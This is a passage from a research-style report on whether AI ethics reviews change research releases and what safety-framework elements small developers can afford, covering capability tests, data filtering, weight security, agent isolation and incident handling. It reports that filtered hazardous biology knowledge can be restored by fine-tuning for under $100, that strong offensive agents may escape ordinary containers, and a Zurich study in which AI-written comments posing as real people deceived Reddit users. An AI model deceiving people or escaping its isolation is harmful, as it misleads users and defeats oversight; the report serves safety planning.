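The team also read the full review histories of 25 papers. Authors often made partial concessions while reviewers could still raise their scores, then left them out of the next version. Only three authors agreed to interviews, too few to represent the field, and one compared peer review to a coin flip. But the review histories suggest that many authors treat an ethics concern as an obstacle to publication, which usually disappears once the paper goes to another conference.

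The true effect of the flags could be higher or lower than 17%. Some authors would have made the same changes anyway, and Nishi and colleagues had no comparison group of similar papers without flags. But their method misses projects that authors abandoned because of a flag, and it leaves out papers that ICLR accepted, whose authors may have had to satisfy the reviewers first.

Mistaken flags make the ICLR figure look worse than it is, because authors can reasonably ignore them. *Reflections on the NeurIPS 2022 Ethics Review Process* (Luccioni, Raji and colleagues, 2022) reports that 103 of the 419 flagged papers in the main track had no apparent ethical issue. ACL's *2021Q3 Reports* (2021) describe 50 of about 247 referrals as errors. If a quarter of the ICLR flags were also mistaken, authors still changed their work in only about 23% of the cases that deserved it.

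Reviewers are also inconsistent about which papers to flag. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (2023) describes a 2021 experiment in which NeurIPS sent 882 papers to two independent committees. One committee flagged 23 papers and the other flagged 22, but only three papers were flagged by both. Chance alone would have produced an overlap of about 0.6 papers, so the flags weren't purely random, but a paper flagged by one committee still had only about a 13% chance of being flagged by the other.

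Specialists agreed more often when reviewing papers that had already been flagged. Bengio, Raji and colleagues report in *A Retrospective on the NeurIPS 2021 Ethics Review Process* that in 61% of papers with two ethics reviews, at least one reviewer saw no ethical issue. In 42% of those cases, the other reviewer did see one. The two reviewers therefore disagreed on about 26% of all papers with two ethics reviews, compared with the 50% expected if each had decided by coin toss.

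The NeurIPS organisers had to search submissions for terms related to surveillance and biometric data because reviewers had missed papers with obvious problems. This suggests that conferences have more trouble finding the papers that need scrutiny than judging them. For small developers, factual triage questions such as "Did you train on virology protocols?" should work better than waiting for a reviewer to become alarmed, because the answers don't depend on who reads the paper.

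A conference can force changes by making acceptance conditional on them. NeurIPS did this with eight papers in 2021 and eventually accepted all eight. It rejected a ninth because the authors could not have made the necessary changes in time. Bengio and colleagues give no details of the changes to the eight papers. Conditional acceptance is a much stronger incentive than a comment in a review, but it affected fewer than one in a thousand of the 9,122 submissions.

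Reviewers flagged 3.77% of papers in 2023, down from 4.37% the year before. NeurIPS read the drop as a sign that researchers were taking ethics more seriously. It could equally mean that reviewers had become more reluctant to flag papers, especially since the 2023 form required them to name a specific area of concern.

Stanford's Ethics and Society Review reaches researchers much earlier, before they receive a grant. *ESR* (Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues, 2021) evaluated the review's first year. The panel asked for a further response from all six large projects and ten of the 35 smaller ones, and eventually supported every proposal. It raised at least one ethical issue that the researchers had not written about in 26 of the 35 smaller projects.

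Researchers from 23 of those 35 projects answered a survey, and 58% of respondents said the review had influenced their project's design. In interviews covering 15 projects, four people named a concrete change. One group considered rebuilding its research around privacy. Another researcher said the panel's concerns were about data the team had already collected, so even a review before funding can come too late.

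These results are encouraging but probably overstate the review's effect. The people who designed the review also led the evaluation, although they brought in outside interviewers. Researchers reported their own behaviour, and nobody had recorded their plans beforehand. Some had applied for the grant partly because they liked the idea of an ethics review. The survey also came too early to show what the teams eventually published.

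The programme has since grown to more than 160 proposals worth over $67 million in research funds, according to a submission to the US National Science Foundation by Stanford HAI (2024), the institute whose grant programmes require the review. Deliberate misuse had come up as a risk in 61% of the projects. The submission has no new measurements of how projects changed, but it includes a case similar to that of the pesticide chemists.

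A team wanted to build an algorithm that predicts whether new chemicals are toxic. An example in the review's form made the researchers realise that somebody could use the algorithm to find poisons. They promised to state its proper uses and monitor who used it. The panel wanted stronger measures, so the team consulted policymakers, companies and other scientists, concluded that existing guidance was inadequate and came back for more help. The review made the researchers think harder, but the submission does not show whether it changed how they released the algorithm.

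### Releases withheld

Research on AI agents that break into computer systems is a good place to look for withheld releases, because the danger is obvious and the researchers understand security. Happe and Cito's *Recognition Without Mitigation* audited 54 papers describing such agents, found through searches in June 2026. Of these, 57% acknowledged that somebody could misuse the work, but only 15% described a concrete measure to reduce that danger. By contrast, 91% described safeguards for the experiment itself, such as running the agent in an isolated environment.

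| What the authors did with the agent | Papers |
|---|---|
| Published the code | 21 |
| Withheld the full code but printed prompts for attacks | 6 |
| Withheld the code or restricted access for security reasons | 4 |
| Did not mention availability | 23 |

Only four of the 54 papers (7%) described a deliberate restriction. The real number could be higher, since some of the 23 groups that said nothing about availability may have kept their code private out of caution. It is unclear whether a review influenced any of the four. Most of the papers came before the 2026 ethics rules at leading security conferences, so repeating the audit in a year or two would give a useful comparison.

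*NLP Security and Ethics, in the Wild* (2025) surveyed papers on attacks against language models and found that, similarly, most did not mention misuse.

The ICLR study also found that some authors had restricted access to their data or changed their release plans. But Nishi and colleagues put these changes in the same category as new consent forms and better oversight, so their totals do not show how many teams published less than they had intended.

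Interviews help explain why volunteers might ignore a checklist. For a study published in 2022, David Gray Widder and colleagues interviewed people who worked on an open-source tool for making deepfakes. Contributors appealed to the free-software principle that anyone may run a program for any purpose. They also tended to believe that technology is neutral, or that somebody else would build the tool if they did not. They accepted more responsibility for flaws in the software than for how people used it.

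That study covered one project, and GitHub has since tightened its rules on deepfake tools. But if many maintainers still think this way, they will be much more willing to fix an unsafe default in an agent tool than to withhold a release because strangers might misuse it. A checklist could prompt the fix by pointing out the flaw, but getting them to withhold a release would probably take a rule from the hosting platform.

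### Harm prevented

None of these studies measured whether reviews or checklists made anyone safer. That would be hard to measure because serious misuse is rare, victims often cannot trace it to a particular model, and researchers cannot observe attacks that were prevented because a model was never released.

Dual-use review in the life sciences is older, but most of the evidence on it concerns how the rules work in practice. *Understanding biosafety practitioner perspectives* (Gillum, Knight and Vogel, 2025) reports on an October 2024 meeting where 45 biosafety officers, compliance staff and researchers discussed that year's American policy on dual-use research, which the government has since replaced. The participants supported the policy's goals but found its definitions unclear, the federal guidance inadequate and the extra administrative work unfunded. They expected universities to interpret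 the same rules differently.

These are informed predictions from the people who would have run the system. The workshop took place before the policy took effect, so it could not show how many projects the policy would flag, what each review would cost or whether laboratories would become safer. Gillum and colleagues also cite research by Basbug and others showing that high-status senior scientists often resist safety requirements, and a university AI committee would have to deal with the same people.

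A University of Zurich experiment shows that a review can identify a problem without preventing it. Over about four months in 2024 and 2025, researchers tested how persuasive AI could be by using it to write more than 1,700 comments on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people invite others to challenge their opinions. The accounts posed as real people, including a rape survivor and a trauma counsellor. The forum's users had not agreed to take part, and its rules prohibited undisclosed AI comments.

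A faculty ethics committee reviewed the plans in 2024. It called the study exceptionally challenging and advised the researchers to justify their approach better, tell participants as much as possible and follow the forum's rules. But its advice was not binding, and the researchers went ahead without telling the users. The forum's moderators made the experiment public in April 2025 and complained to the university. The university issued a formal warning to the lead researcher, and the team decided not to publish the results.

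The committee needed the power to stop the study, or at least someone to check whether the researchers had followed its advice. More expertise would not have solved this problem, because the committee had already foreseen the main complaint. The decision not to publish came after people had already been deceived. One case cannot show how often ethics review fails, since studies that a committee improves or stops rarely make the news. This case is still a strong argument against making an AI release committee purely advisory.

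### What a decisive test would look like

The studies differ in how far their evidence goes:

| Evidence | Text produced | Projects altered | Releases withheld | Harm prevented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jinnath and Zhao: conference checklists | Yes | No | No | No |
| Goldberg and colleagues: AI checklist assistant | Yes | Authors' intentions only | No | No |
| Liang and colleagues: model cards | Yes | No | No | No, only downloads |
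| Nishi and colleagues: flagged papers | Yes | Yes, without a comparison group | Partly, not counted separately | No |
| Bernstein and colleagues: Stanford's review | Yes | Yes, from researchers' own accounts | No | No |
| Happe and Cito: offensive agents | Yes | Only measures described in papers | Yes, but with no link to a review | No |
| Zurich experiment | Yes, the committee's advice | No sign that the advice changed the main design | Results withheld after public complaints | No, the deception took place |

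A convincing test would assign projects to review at random. Several universities could recruit groups that plan to release a model with some potential for misuse. Each group would first record what it intended to publish, when, and with which safeguards. Half would then go to an expert panel, and the rest would follow their university's usual process. The most hazardous projects would have to be left out of the experiment and all reviewed, because withholding review from them would be irresponsible.

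A year later, assessors who did not know which groups had received a review would compare each release with the original plan. They would check whether the group had removed hazardous data, restricted access or kept the weights private, and would test the published models themselves. They would also have to count abandoned projects and look for uploads from personal accounts, because otherwise a review that only led students to publish elsewhere would look like a success.

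The trial would need about 370 projects with a review and 370 without, by the usual statistical standards, if 10% of groups would change their release without a review and 17% would do so after one. The universities might be wise to assign whole laboratories instead of individual projects, because students in the same laboratory talk to each other, but the trial would then need more projects.

Measuring harm directly would be much harder. If one release in 1,000 led to serious misuse and review cut that rate in half, the trial would need about 47,000 projects in each group. Comparing what the groups released is therefore the most realistic test, though it leaves some doubt about how much harm each change prevents.

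A host could run a cheaper version for developers outside universities. Hugging Face could show half of its uploaders a short question about hazardous training data and removed safeguards, then compare the share in each half who turned on the access gate. If the question raised that share from 1% to 2%, about 2,300 uploads in each group would be enough to detect the difference. The host could also test a random sample of the models to check whether uploaders who answered "no" had told the truth.

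## Which framework elements can a small team carry out, and at what cost?

Frontier safety frameworks are written for developers with evaluators, security engineers and lawyers. A team without them can adopt some elements unchanged and others in a reduced form. Some elements are better left to somebody else, and a few are meaningless for a developer who has no employees or no control over downloaded copies. Most of the elements a small team can manage cost little money, but all take time.

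### How much time maintainers have

Most open-source maintainers are unpaid. Tidelift's *60% of maintainers are (still) not paid for their work* is based on a mid-2024 survey of more than 400 maintainers. FOSSlife's *Most Open Source Software Maintainers Are Unpaid* reports that 44% of respondents to Tidelift's 2023 survey maintained their project alone. Help Net Security's *Unpaid open source maintainers struggle with increased security demands* reports that only 7% of unpaid maintainers spent more than 20 hours a week on their projects, compared with 81% of professional maintainers.

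On average, maintainers spend 11% of their time on security, according to DevOps.com's *Survey finds compensation drives better open source software security behavior*. For someone who gives a project ten hours a week, that comes to:

10 hours × 52 weeks × 0.11 = about 57 hours a year

Any new safety duty has to fit into those 57 hours or take time from the rest of the project.

Pay seems to help maintainers follow important security and maintenance practices. Those who are paid are 55% more likely to do so, according to Help Net Security's *Paid open-source maintainers spend more time on security*. But companies may prefer to pay for projects that are already well run, and Tidelift, which did the survey, is in the business of paying maintainers on behalf of companies. Pay also wouldn't stop every maintainer from quitting. Among those who had quit or considered it, 51% had lost interest,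 44% felt burned out, and 38% said the pay was too low, according to Sonar's *Maintainer burnout is real*.

AI has since added to the workload. *AI slop is piling up highest on the biggest open-source projects* (Zorz, 2026) describes a Linux Foundation survey of 234 contributors and maintainers, who estimated that about a quarter of the code changes they receive are low quality or AI-generated. On projects with more than 50 contributors, the share was close to a third, and burnout had become the main worry about AI-assisted work. These surveys cover open-source software in general, so AI projects may differ.

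### Deciding in advance what would stop a release

In an hour or two, a small team can write its own one-page version of a company's capability thresholds. The page should name a test, a score that would trigger action, and what the team will do if the model reaches that score. The team should write it before training starts, because a group that has spent three weeks on a model and has a deadline on Friday will find reasons to publish it. Sending a dated copy to somebody outside the group makes the page harder to rewrite later.

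Numerical criteria suit a small team better than descriptive ones, because the team has no committee to interpret descriptions. METR notes that xAI and Magic rely heavily on benchmark scores, unlike most other companies. Where no good benchmark exists, a specialist can help. Under Microsoft's framework, a model counts as low risk for weapons of mass destruction if it doesn't answer the relevant questions or gives only information that is already public. A toxicologist could apply that standard to a pesticide model in an afternoon.

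The team should write conditions only for dangers that its project could plausibly create. The students with the legal model need a line about weakened safeguards and perhaps one about invented precedents, but not a threshold for automated AI research. With that limit, a small team can adopt this element unchanged.

### Testing with free tools

The software for testing is free. Inspect, a framework from the UK AI Security Institute, lets a developer combine a set of questions or tasks, a way of running the model on them and a way of scoring the results. It logs every run, and a companion collection has many ready-made tests.

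Running the tests can also be cheap. *The Paradox of Robustness* (2026), a study of how models make decisions, needed 16,564 calls to eight mostly small or inexpensive models, which cost $5.35 and took about nine hours on consumer hardware. For *Playing log(N)-Questions over Wikipedia Abstracts* (2026), an unfunded researcher had six leading models play 408 guessing games for $363, plus about $68 for trial and discarded runs. The researcher found waiting time more limiting than money, since the slowest model took more than 25 hours.

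Tests of agents cost far more because each task takes many steps. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) collects prices for many benchmarks. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* ran agents 21,730 times for about $40,000, an average of $1.84 a run. The choice of model can affect the cost more than the number of tasks does, as in *EarthVerse* (2026), a benchmark for scientific agents working on natural hazards and other Earth systems.

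| What the money bought | Cost | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 16,564 short calls to eight models | $5.35 | *The Paradox of Robustness* |
| 408 guessing games with six leading models | $363 | *Playing log(N)-Questions over Wikipedia Abstracts* |
| One agent on 50 programming problems | $4 to $1,600 | Hugging Face |
| One agent on GAIA, a set of general assistant tasks | $7.80 to $2,829 | Hugging Face |
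| One model on a benchmark about Earth systems | $43 to $3,272 | *EarthVerse* |
| One agent reproducing 20 research papers | About $9,500 | Hugging Face |
| Nine models on nine agent benchmarks | About $40,000 | *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* |

Small teams can often reduce the cost of a question-and-answer test by using fewer questions. Researchers cut one popular benchmark from 14,000 questions to 100 and could still estimate the full score with an error of about 2%. According to Hugging Face, the best general method reduces the cost of testing agents by only a factor of 2 to 3.5.

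A short test is good for estimating an average score but poor at finding rare failures. If a model passes all of n independent trials, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 3 ÷ n, at the usual 95% confidence level. A model that refuses 100 out of 100 harmful requests could therefore comply with about 3% of such requests. It would have to refuse about 1,000 in a row to lower that limit to 0.3%.

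Agents also behave differently from run to run. Hugging Face notes that on one customer-service benchmark, an agent that succeeded in 60% of single runs succeeded eight times in a row only 25% of the time. On an early version of the same benchmark, an agent that did nothing passed 38% of the airline tasks. A maintainer should therefore repeat each safety test several times and read some of the logs instead of trusting the score.

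Tests for dangerous knowledge need particular care. WMDP-Bio is a free set of four-option multiple-choice questions about biology that might be relevant to weapons. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper et al., 2025) found that always choosing the longest answer scores 46%, compared with 25% for random guessing. The paper's more robust version removes the questions that three models could answer from the options alone, which leaves 868. A small team could run these on the original model and on its own version in less than an hour of chip time. A score near 50% would have a margin of error of about 3.3 percentage points, so the team would notice a large increase in knowledge but could miss a small one.

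Even the better version tests only knowledge, which is only part of what somebody needs to make a weapon. A low score is useful for a legal model, which nobody expects to be a problem, but a specialist has to test the virology model. The EU's code of practice suggests at least 20 working days for most severe risks, which would cost at least $20,000 at an assumed $1,000 a day. Small teams can therefore do a reduced form of capability testing on ordinary models, but somebody else should test flagged ones.

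Sharing results would reduce the cost for everyone. Hugging Face says that companies, academics and auditors keep paying for the same tests because most of them publish only a final score. Every Eval Ever, a free project, converts logs from Inspect and similar tools into a common format. If the company that trained the original model published its logs in that format, the four students would have to test only their own version.

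### Filtering the training data

Leaving hazardous material out of the training data prevents a model from learning it, while training the model to refuse dangerous requests only changes how it responds.

O'Brien and colleagues, who work at the nonprofit EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, tried this on language models with 6.9 billion parameters. Their filter has two stages:

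1. A program searches every document for terms from a list that a language model had drawn up from 24,453 biology papers. More than 90% of documents contain fewer than two of the terms and go straight into the training data.
2. A small language model reads each remaining document and estimates whether it contains hazardous knowledge. Documents above a set score stay out.

For a stricter version, the team skipped the second stage and left out every document the search had flagged, about 8% of the total.

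Running the full filter took about a day and a half on 80 Nvidia H100 chips. At $2.50 to $4 an hour per chip, that would cost a group between $7,200 and $11,500. O'Brien and colleagues estimate that the filter uses less than 1% of the computation used in training. Its share of the rental bill would be higher, at about 14% if each chip sustained 3 × 10^14 operations per second during training. Anyone who can pay for the training could still afford the filter. The team has published its code, data and models, so another group could reuse much of the work.

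The filtered models did no better than chance when they judged each answer to the biology questions without seeing the alternatives. Their general abilities did not suffer noticeably. The filtering also withstood 10,000 steps of further training on 305 million tokens of hazardous biology text, more than ten times as much training as other safeguards withstood.

The most useful result for small developers is that the filtered models still lacked knowledge of the hazardous biology after further training on ordinary Wikipedia text. A rival method, which scrambles a trained model's internal processing of dangerous topics, quickly stopped working under the same training. Students who start from a filtered model are therefore much less likely to restore a dangerous ability by accident.

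A model trained on filtered data can still use hazardous information if somebody puts it in the prompt or connects the model to a search tool. Filtering works for knowledge but may do little about behaviour such as writing threats, which a model can learn from ordinary text. The team tried to strengthen its models by adding false biology documents to the training data, but this did not help much and sometimes made matters worse.

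Only a developer who trains a model from scratch can filter all of its training data. Someone who fine-tunes a model can filter only the data they add, which takes a keyword search and a few hours of reading for a set of 5,000 court judgments. The main duty to filter should therefore fall on the companies and university groups that train the original models.

### Does the exclusion last?

Evo 2, the best-known academic example of filtering, was trained without the genomes of any viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes humans, other animals and plants. Fine-tuning on such genomes later improved some of the model's hazardous abilities, but nobody trained an unfiltered Evo 2 for comparison, so it is hard to tell how much ability the exclusion had removed or how much fine-tuning restored.

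Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues made that comparison with a different model design, ESM-2, in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026). They trained models of five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, on data with and without viral proteins. They then tested each model on tasks that included predicting the effects of mutations.

At the largest size, filtering lowered the average correlation between predicted and measured effects by 0.124 for viral proteins and left it almost unchanged for other proteins. The protection was uneven, with the correlation falling by 0.342 for retroviruses, which include HIV, but by only 0.018 for the family that includes influenza. A developer who announced that a model had "no viral training data" could give users a false sense of safety about some of the viruses most likely to cause a pandemic.

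The lost ability was also cheap to restore. Fine-tuning the largest model on the missing proteins until it fully recovered took 14 to 24 × 10^18 operations, or $47 to $79 of chip time. That is less than half a percent of the original training compute. Recovering only the ability to predict mutations would cost about $16 to $23 at the same rates.

Maiwald and colleagues calculate that somebody could undo the filtering in *Deep Ignorance* for less than $100 as well. The two studies agree more than they seem to, because resisting 10,000 steps of training is impressive compared with other safeguards, but training a model of this size for that long is inexpensive. An attacker still needs suitable data and some skill in machine learning, which would stop some people. Undoing the filtering also costs more on larger models.

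Groups that rely on filtering should therefore test what a determined user could recover. *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (2025) offers a design for this. It tests Evo 2 before and after fine-tuning on the filtered-out viral genomes, measuring how well the model handles new viral sequences and predicts the effects of mutations and the severity of a virus.

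Filtering is worth doing because it costs little and makes accidents and casual misuse less likely. But filtering does not justify publishing the weights of a model that would otherwise be too dangerous to release.

### Securing weights and signing files

Theft hardly matters if a small team plans to publish a model's weights next week, and the weights can't be kept secret once they are public.

Security matters while a team is deciding whether to release a model, and afterward if it decides not to. An 8-billion-parameter model takes up about 16 gigabytes, so someone could copy it onto a cheap memory stick. For a model flagged in triage, the team should encrypt the files, limit access to named people, require a second login step and keep the weights out of shared folders. This takes an hour or two and costs nothing. These measures would stop a curious classmate but not a foreign intelligence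 service, so a group with a truly dangerous model should move it to a secure facility or delete it.

A digital signature lets users check that the file they downloaded is the one the developer published, though it does not show that the model is safe. OpenSSF offers a free tool for signing models. Developers should also publish weights in a format such as safetensors, which cannot run hidden code when somebody opens the file.

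Software maintainers have taken basic security precautions for years. One example is curl, a data-transfer tool with billions of installations. In *High volume AI vulnerability reports*, its lead developer, Stenberg (2026), lists the project's ordinary precautions, which include signed releases and a second login step for everyone who can change the code. Academic labs and individual developers can adopt release signing without modification.

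### Monitoring users and isolating agents

A small team can watch for misuse of an online demo. It can limit the number of requests, pass them through a free filter, tell users that it will keep logs for a month, and switch the demo off. Setting this up might take half a day. Monitoring downloads doesn't reveal misuse, because the developer sees how many people took the file but not what they do with it.

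Isolation matters when a team experiments with agents. The usual method is a container, a walled-off part of a computer where a program normally can't reach files outside it. The team gives the agent fake accounts and a spending limit, but no saved passwords, and no internet connection unless the task needs one. Inspect can run an agent's commands inside such a container. According to Slashdot's *How Will AI Affect Open Source Development?* (2026), OpenSSF's new guide to finding software flaws with AI also explains how to isolate the AI.

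Happe and Cito's audit found that most researchers who study offensive agents already take such precautions. A small team can adopt this element unchanged unless it is testing how well an agent can break into computers. An agent that is very good at this might escape from an ordinary container, so the team needs a separate machine with no network connection, or access to one at an institute.

### Reports and withdrawal

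A small team can handle incident reporting with an address where people can report problems, a promise to answer and a plan for what happens next. The plan should cover who can take the download down, how the team will warn users and which earlier version users should go back to. Writing the plan takes about an hour and saves the team from inventing a procedure during a crisis.

Answering reports takes the most time. Stenberg says each one takes hours to days to assess, and better reports take longer, but confirmed problems are usually quick to fix. AI has changed the reports curl receives. The project stopped paying rewards for reports in February 2026 after a flood of them described invented flaws. By April, according to Zorz, the false reports had stopped and good ones, nearly all written with AI's help, kept increasing.

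Better-equipped parties can do much of the sorting. *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes* (Wolf and Cochran, 2026) describes a pilot in which GitHub and Microsoft reduced thousands of AI findings to 99 checked reports and sent them privately to six projects, an average of 16.5 each. If each report took five hours, the average project would need more than 80 hours, well over the 57 that a typical volunteer might have in a year. Hosts should therefore send a proposed fix with the report whenever they can.

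### A second reader, an auditor and a way to object

In a small team, one author can take responsibility for safety, and a reviewer from outside the project can take the place of a company's board or committee. The reviewer reads the stop conditions, the test results and the model card, and can delay the release until the team has answered any objections. Two or three hours should be enough to review an ordinary model.

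The second reader should not be a co-author, because a co-author would also want to publish. A student can ask someone in another laboratory, and maintainers who work alone could exchange reviews.

A full outside audit requires expertise and access that a friend does not have. Small teams should not have to buy one for a harmless model. When triage flags a serious hazard, a public institute, the funder or the university should arrange and pay for the audit.

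An anonymous whistleblower channel offers little anonymity in a group of four, since the supervisor would have only three suspects. A student who objects to a release needs to be able to take the objection to someone outside the group who has the power to investigate, such as the university's research-integrity office. The group can list that office's address on the same page as its stop conditions. A maintainer who works alone has no staff to protect and so doesn't need a whistleblower channel.

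The last element is publishing the framework and keeping it up to date. A small team can do this in a dated section of the model card or the project's front page. The developer should revise that section with each major release.

### What the published compliance estimates cover

Opponents of regulation often quote much larger costs than these. *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (2026) repeats two older estimates for the EU's AI Act: up to €400,000 for some kinds of system, and up to 17% of a system's total cost.

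The Center for Data Innovation attributed the first figure, a cost of up to €400,000, to the EU's own impact assessment. CEPS (2021), a Brussels think tank, objected. The original numbers came from a CEPS study, which estimated that a company would pay €193,000 to €330,000 to set up a quality management system from scratch, plus €71,400 a year to maintain it. The top of that range plus one year's maintenance is €401,400, which may explain the €400,000 figure. CEPS pointed out that a company with an existing system would pay less, and that the requirement applies only to providers of high-risk AI.

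*€31bn cost on Europe's Innovators*, an opinion piece against the Act in The Parliament Magazine, cites a newer estimate from the German AI Association, an industry group. The association puts the yearly cost at €300,000, including more than €200,000 for certification and €100,000 for staff. The association's members would benefit from lighter rules, so the figure is probably not an underestimate.

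These sums could ruin a small company that sells software for screening job applicants. They are a poor guide to the cost of publishing a fine-tuned model, which normally does not count as a high-risk system. The high-risk rules could apply to the four students if they turned their legal model into a product for judges, and an open licence would not exempt them. They should ask the university's lawyers first.

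### Illustration: four students and a legal model

This example is invented, and its hours are rough guesses. The four students want to publish the weights of their legal model. Under their stop conditions, they will hold the model back if its rate of complying with harmful requests is more than 5 percentage points above the original model's, or if the second reader has an unanswered objection.

| Task | Hours | Dollars |
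|---|---|---|
| Answer the triage questions and write the stop conditions | 3 | 0 |
| Search the judgments for confidential or hazardous text | 4 | 0 |
| Put 500 harmful requests to both models and check the scoring | 6 | 15 |
| Ask both models the 868 biology questions | 2 | 5 |
| Check 100 summaries for invented precedents | 10 | 0 |
| Have a second reader review the release | 3 | 0 |
| Write the model card and withdrawal plan, and sign the files | 4 | 0 |
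| Answer reports for a year | 12 | 0 |
| **Total** | **44** | **20** |

If the team's time is valued at $40 an hour, the whole programme costs $1,780. The dollar figures are low because a commercial model can do the first round of scoring. At the price paid for Claude Haiku 4.5 in *The Paradox of Robustness*, 1,000 short calls cost about $1.26.

Suppose the original model complies with 2% of the harmful requests and the students' version with 14%. The increase is 12 points, so they stop. They add examples of refusals to their data, retrain the model for about $20, and repeat the test. If the new version complies with 3%, they can publish it. If it still fails, they should ask the original developer or a safety researcher for help before trying again.

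If the students were using virology protocols instead of legal judgments, they would stop at the first line of the table, after three hours and before training anything. They would then consult the university's committee or a biosecurity specialist. The $20,000 test would cost about eleven times as much as their whole programme for the legal model. If nobody will pay for it, they should keep the weights private.

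### Illustration: one maintainer and an agent tool

In another invented example, a volunteer spends ten hours a week on a tool that lets a language model read email, edit files and run commands. The volunteer has about 57 hours a year for security.

| Task in the first year | Hours | Dollars |
|---|---|---|
| Make the tool ask before it deletes, sends or pays for anything | 8 | 0 |
| Build an isolated test environment with fake accounts | 6 | 0 |
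| Run 20 tasks three times each with two models, twice a year | 8 | 442 |
| Set up private reporting and write a security policy | 2 | 0 |
| Sign releases and require a second login step | 3 | 0 |
| Describe the tool's limits and what happens if the project ends | 2 | 0 |
| Assess six security reports at five hours each | 30 | 0 |
| **Total** | **59** | **442** |

The 240 test runs would cost about $442 at *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*'s average of $1.84 per run. The maintainer could save money by using cheaper models for routine checks. In *EarthVerse*, for example, DeepSeek V4 Flash scored 73.5 for $44, while Claude Fable 5 scored 85 for $3,272. But users will connect the tool to the strongest models they can afford, so at least one test a year should use a leading model. The companies that sell those models could easily donate the credits.

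The total is just over the 57 hours available. In later years it would fall to 38, because the maintainer would not repeat the setup tasks. But if 20 reports arrived in the first year instead of six, the total would rise to 129 hours. The maintainer should ask for help well before that, from a foundation, the host or a company that uses the tool.

Two other events should make the maintainer stop. If attackers are already using a flaw that the maintainer cannot fix within a day or two, the maintainer should switch off the affected feature, warn users and call in the host's security team. If a contributor offers to connect the tool to a model that designs proteins or viruses, the maintainer should not accept the change until a biosecurity specialist has looked at the combination.

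### Verdicts

| Element | Verdict for a small developer | Who should carry it out |
|---|---|---|
| Conditions that would stop a release | Transferable as it stands | The developer, before training |
| Basic capability and refusal tests | Transferable in reduced form | The developer, with free tools |
| Specialist tests of a flagged model | Better done by someone else | A public institute or specialist, with the funder or university paying |
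| Filtering data for a model trained from scratch | Transferable as it stands, though users can undo it | Whoever trains the original model |
| Filtering data for fine-tuning | Transferable in reduced form | The developer |
| Weight security before release | Transferable in reduced form | The developer; a secure facility for a dangerous model |
| Weight security after open release | Meaningless | Nobody |
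| Signed files | Transferable as it stands | The developer |
| Monitoring a hosted demo | Transferable in reduced form | The developer, with the host's tools |
| Monitoring downloaded copies | Meaningless | Nobody |
| Isolating agents in experiments | Transferable as it stands, except for strong cyberattack skills | The developer; an institute for the exception |
| Contact for reports and withdrawal plan | Transferable in reduced form | The developer, with the host sorting reports and offering fixes |
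| Named responsibility and a review board | Transferable in reduced form | One author and a second reader |
| Outside audit | Better done by someone else | A public institute, funder or university, for flagged models only |
| Whistleblower channel | Better done by someone else for a group; meaningless for one person | The university's research-integrity office |
| Publishing and revising the framework | Transferable in reduced form | The developer, in the model card or project page |
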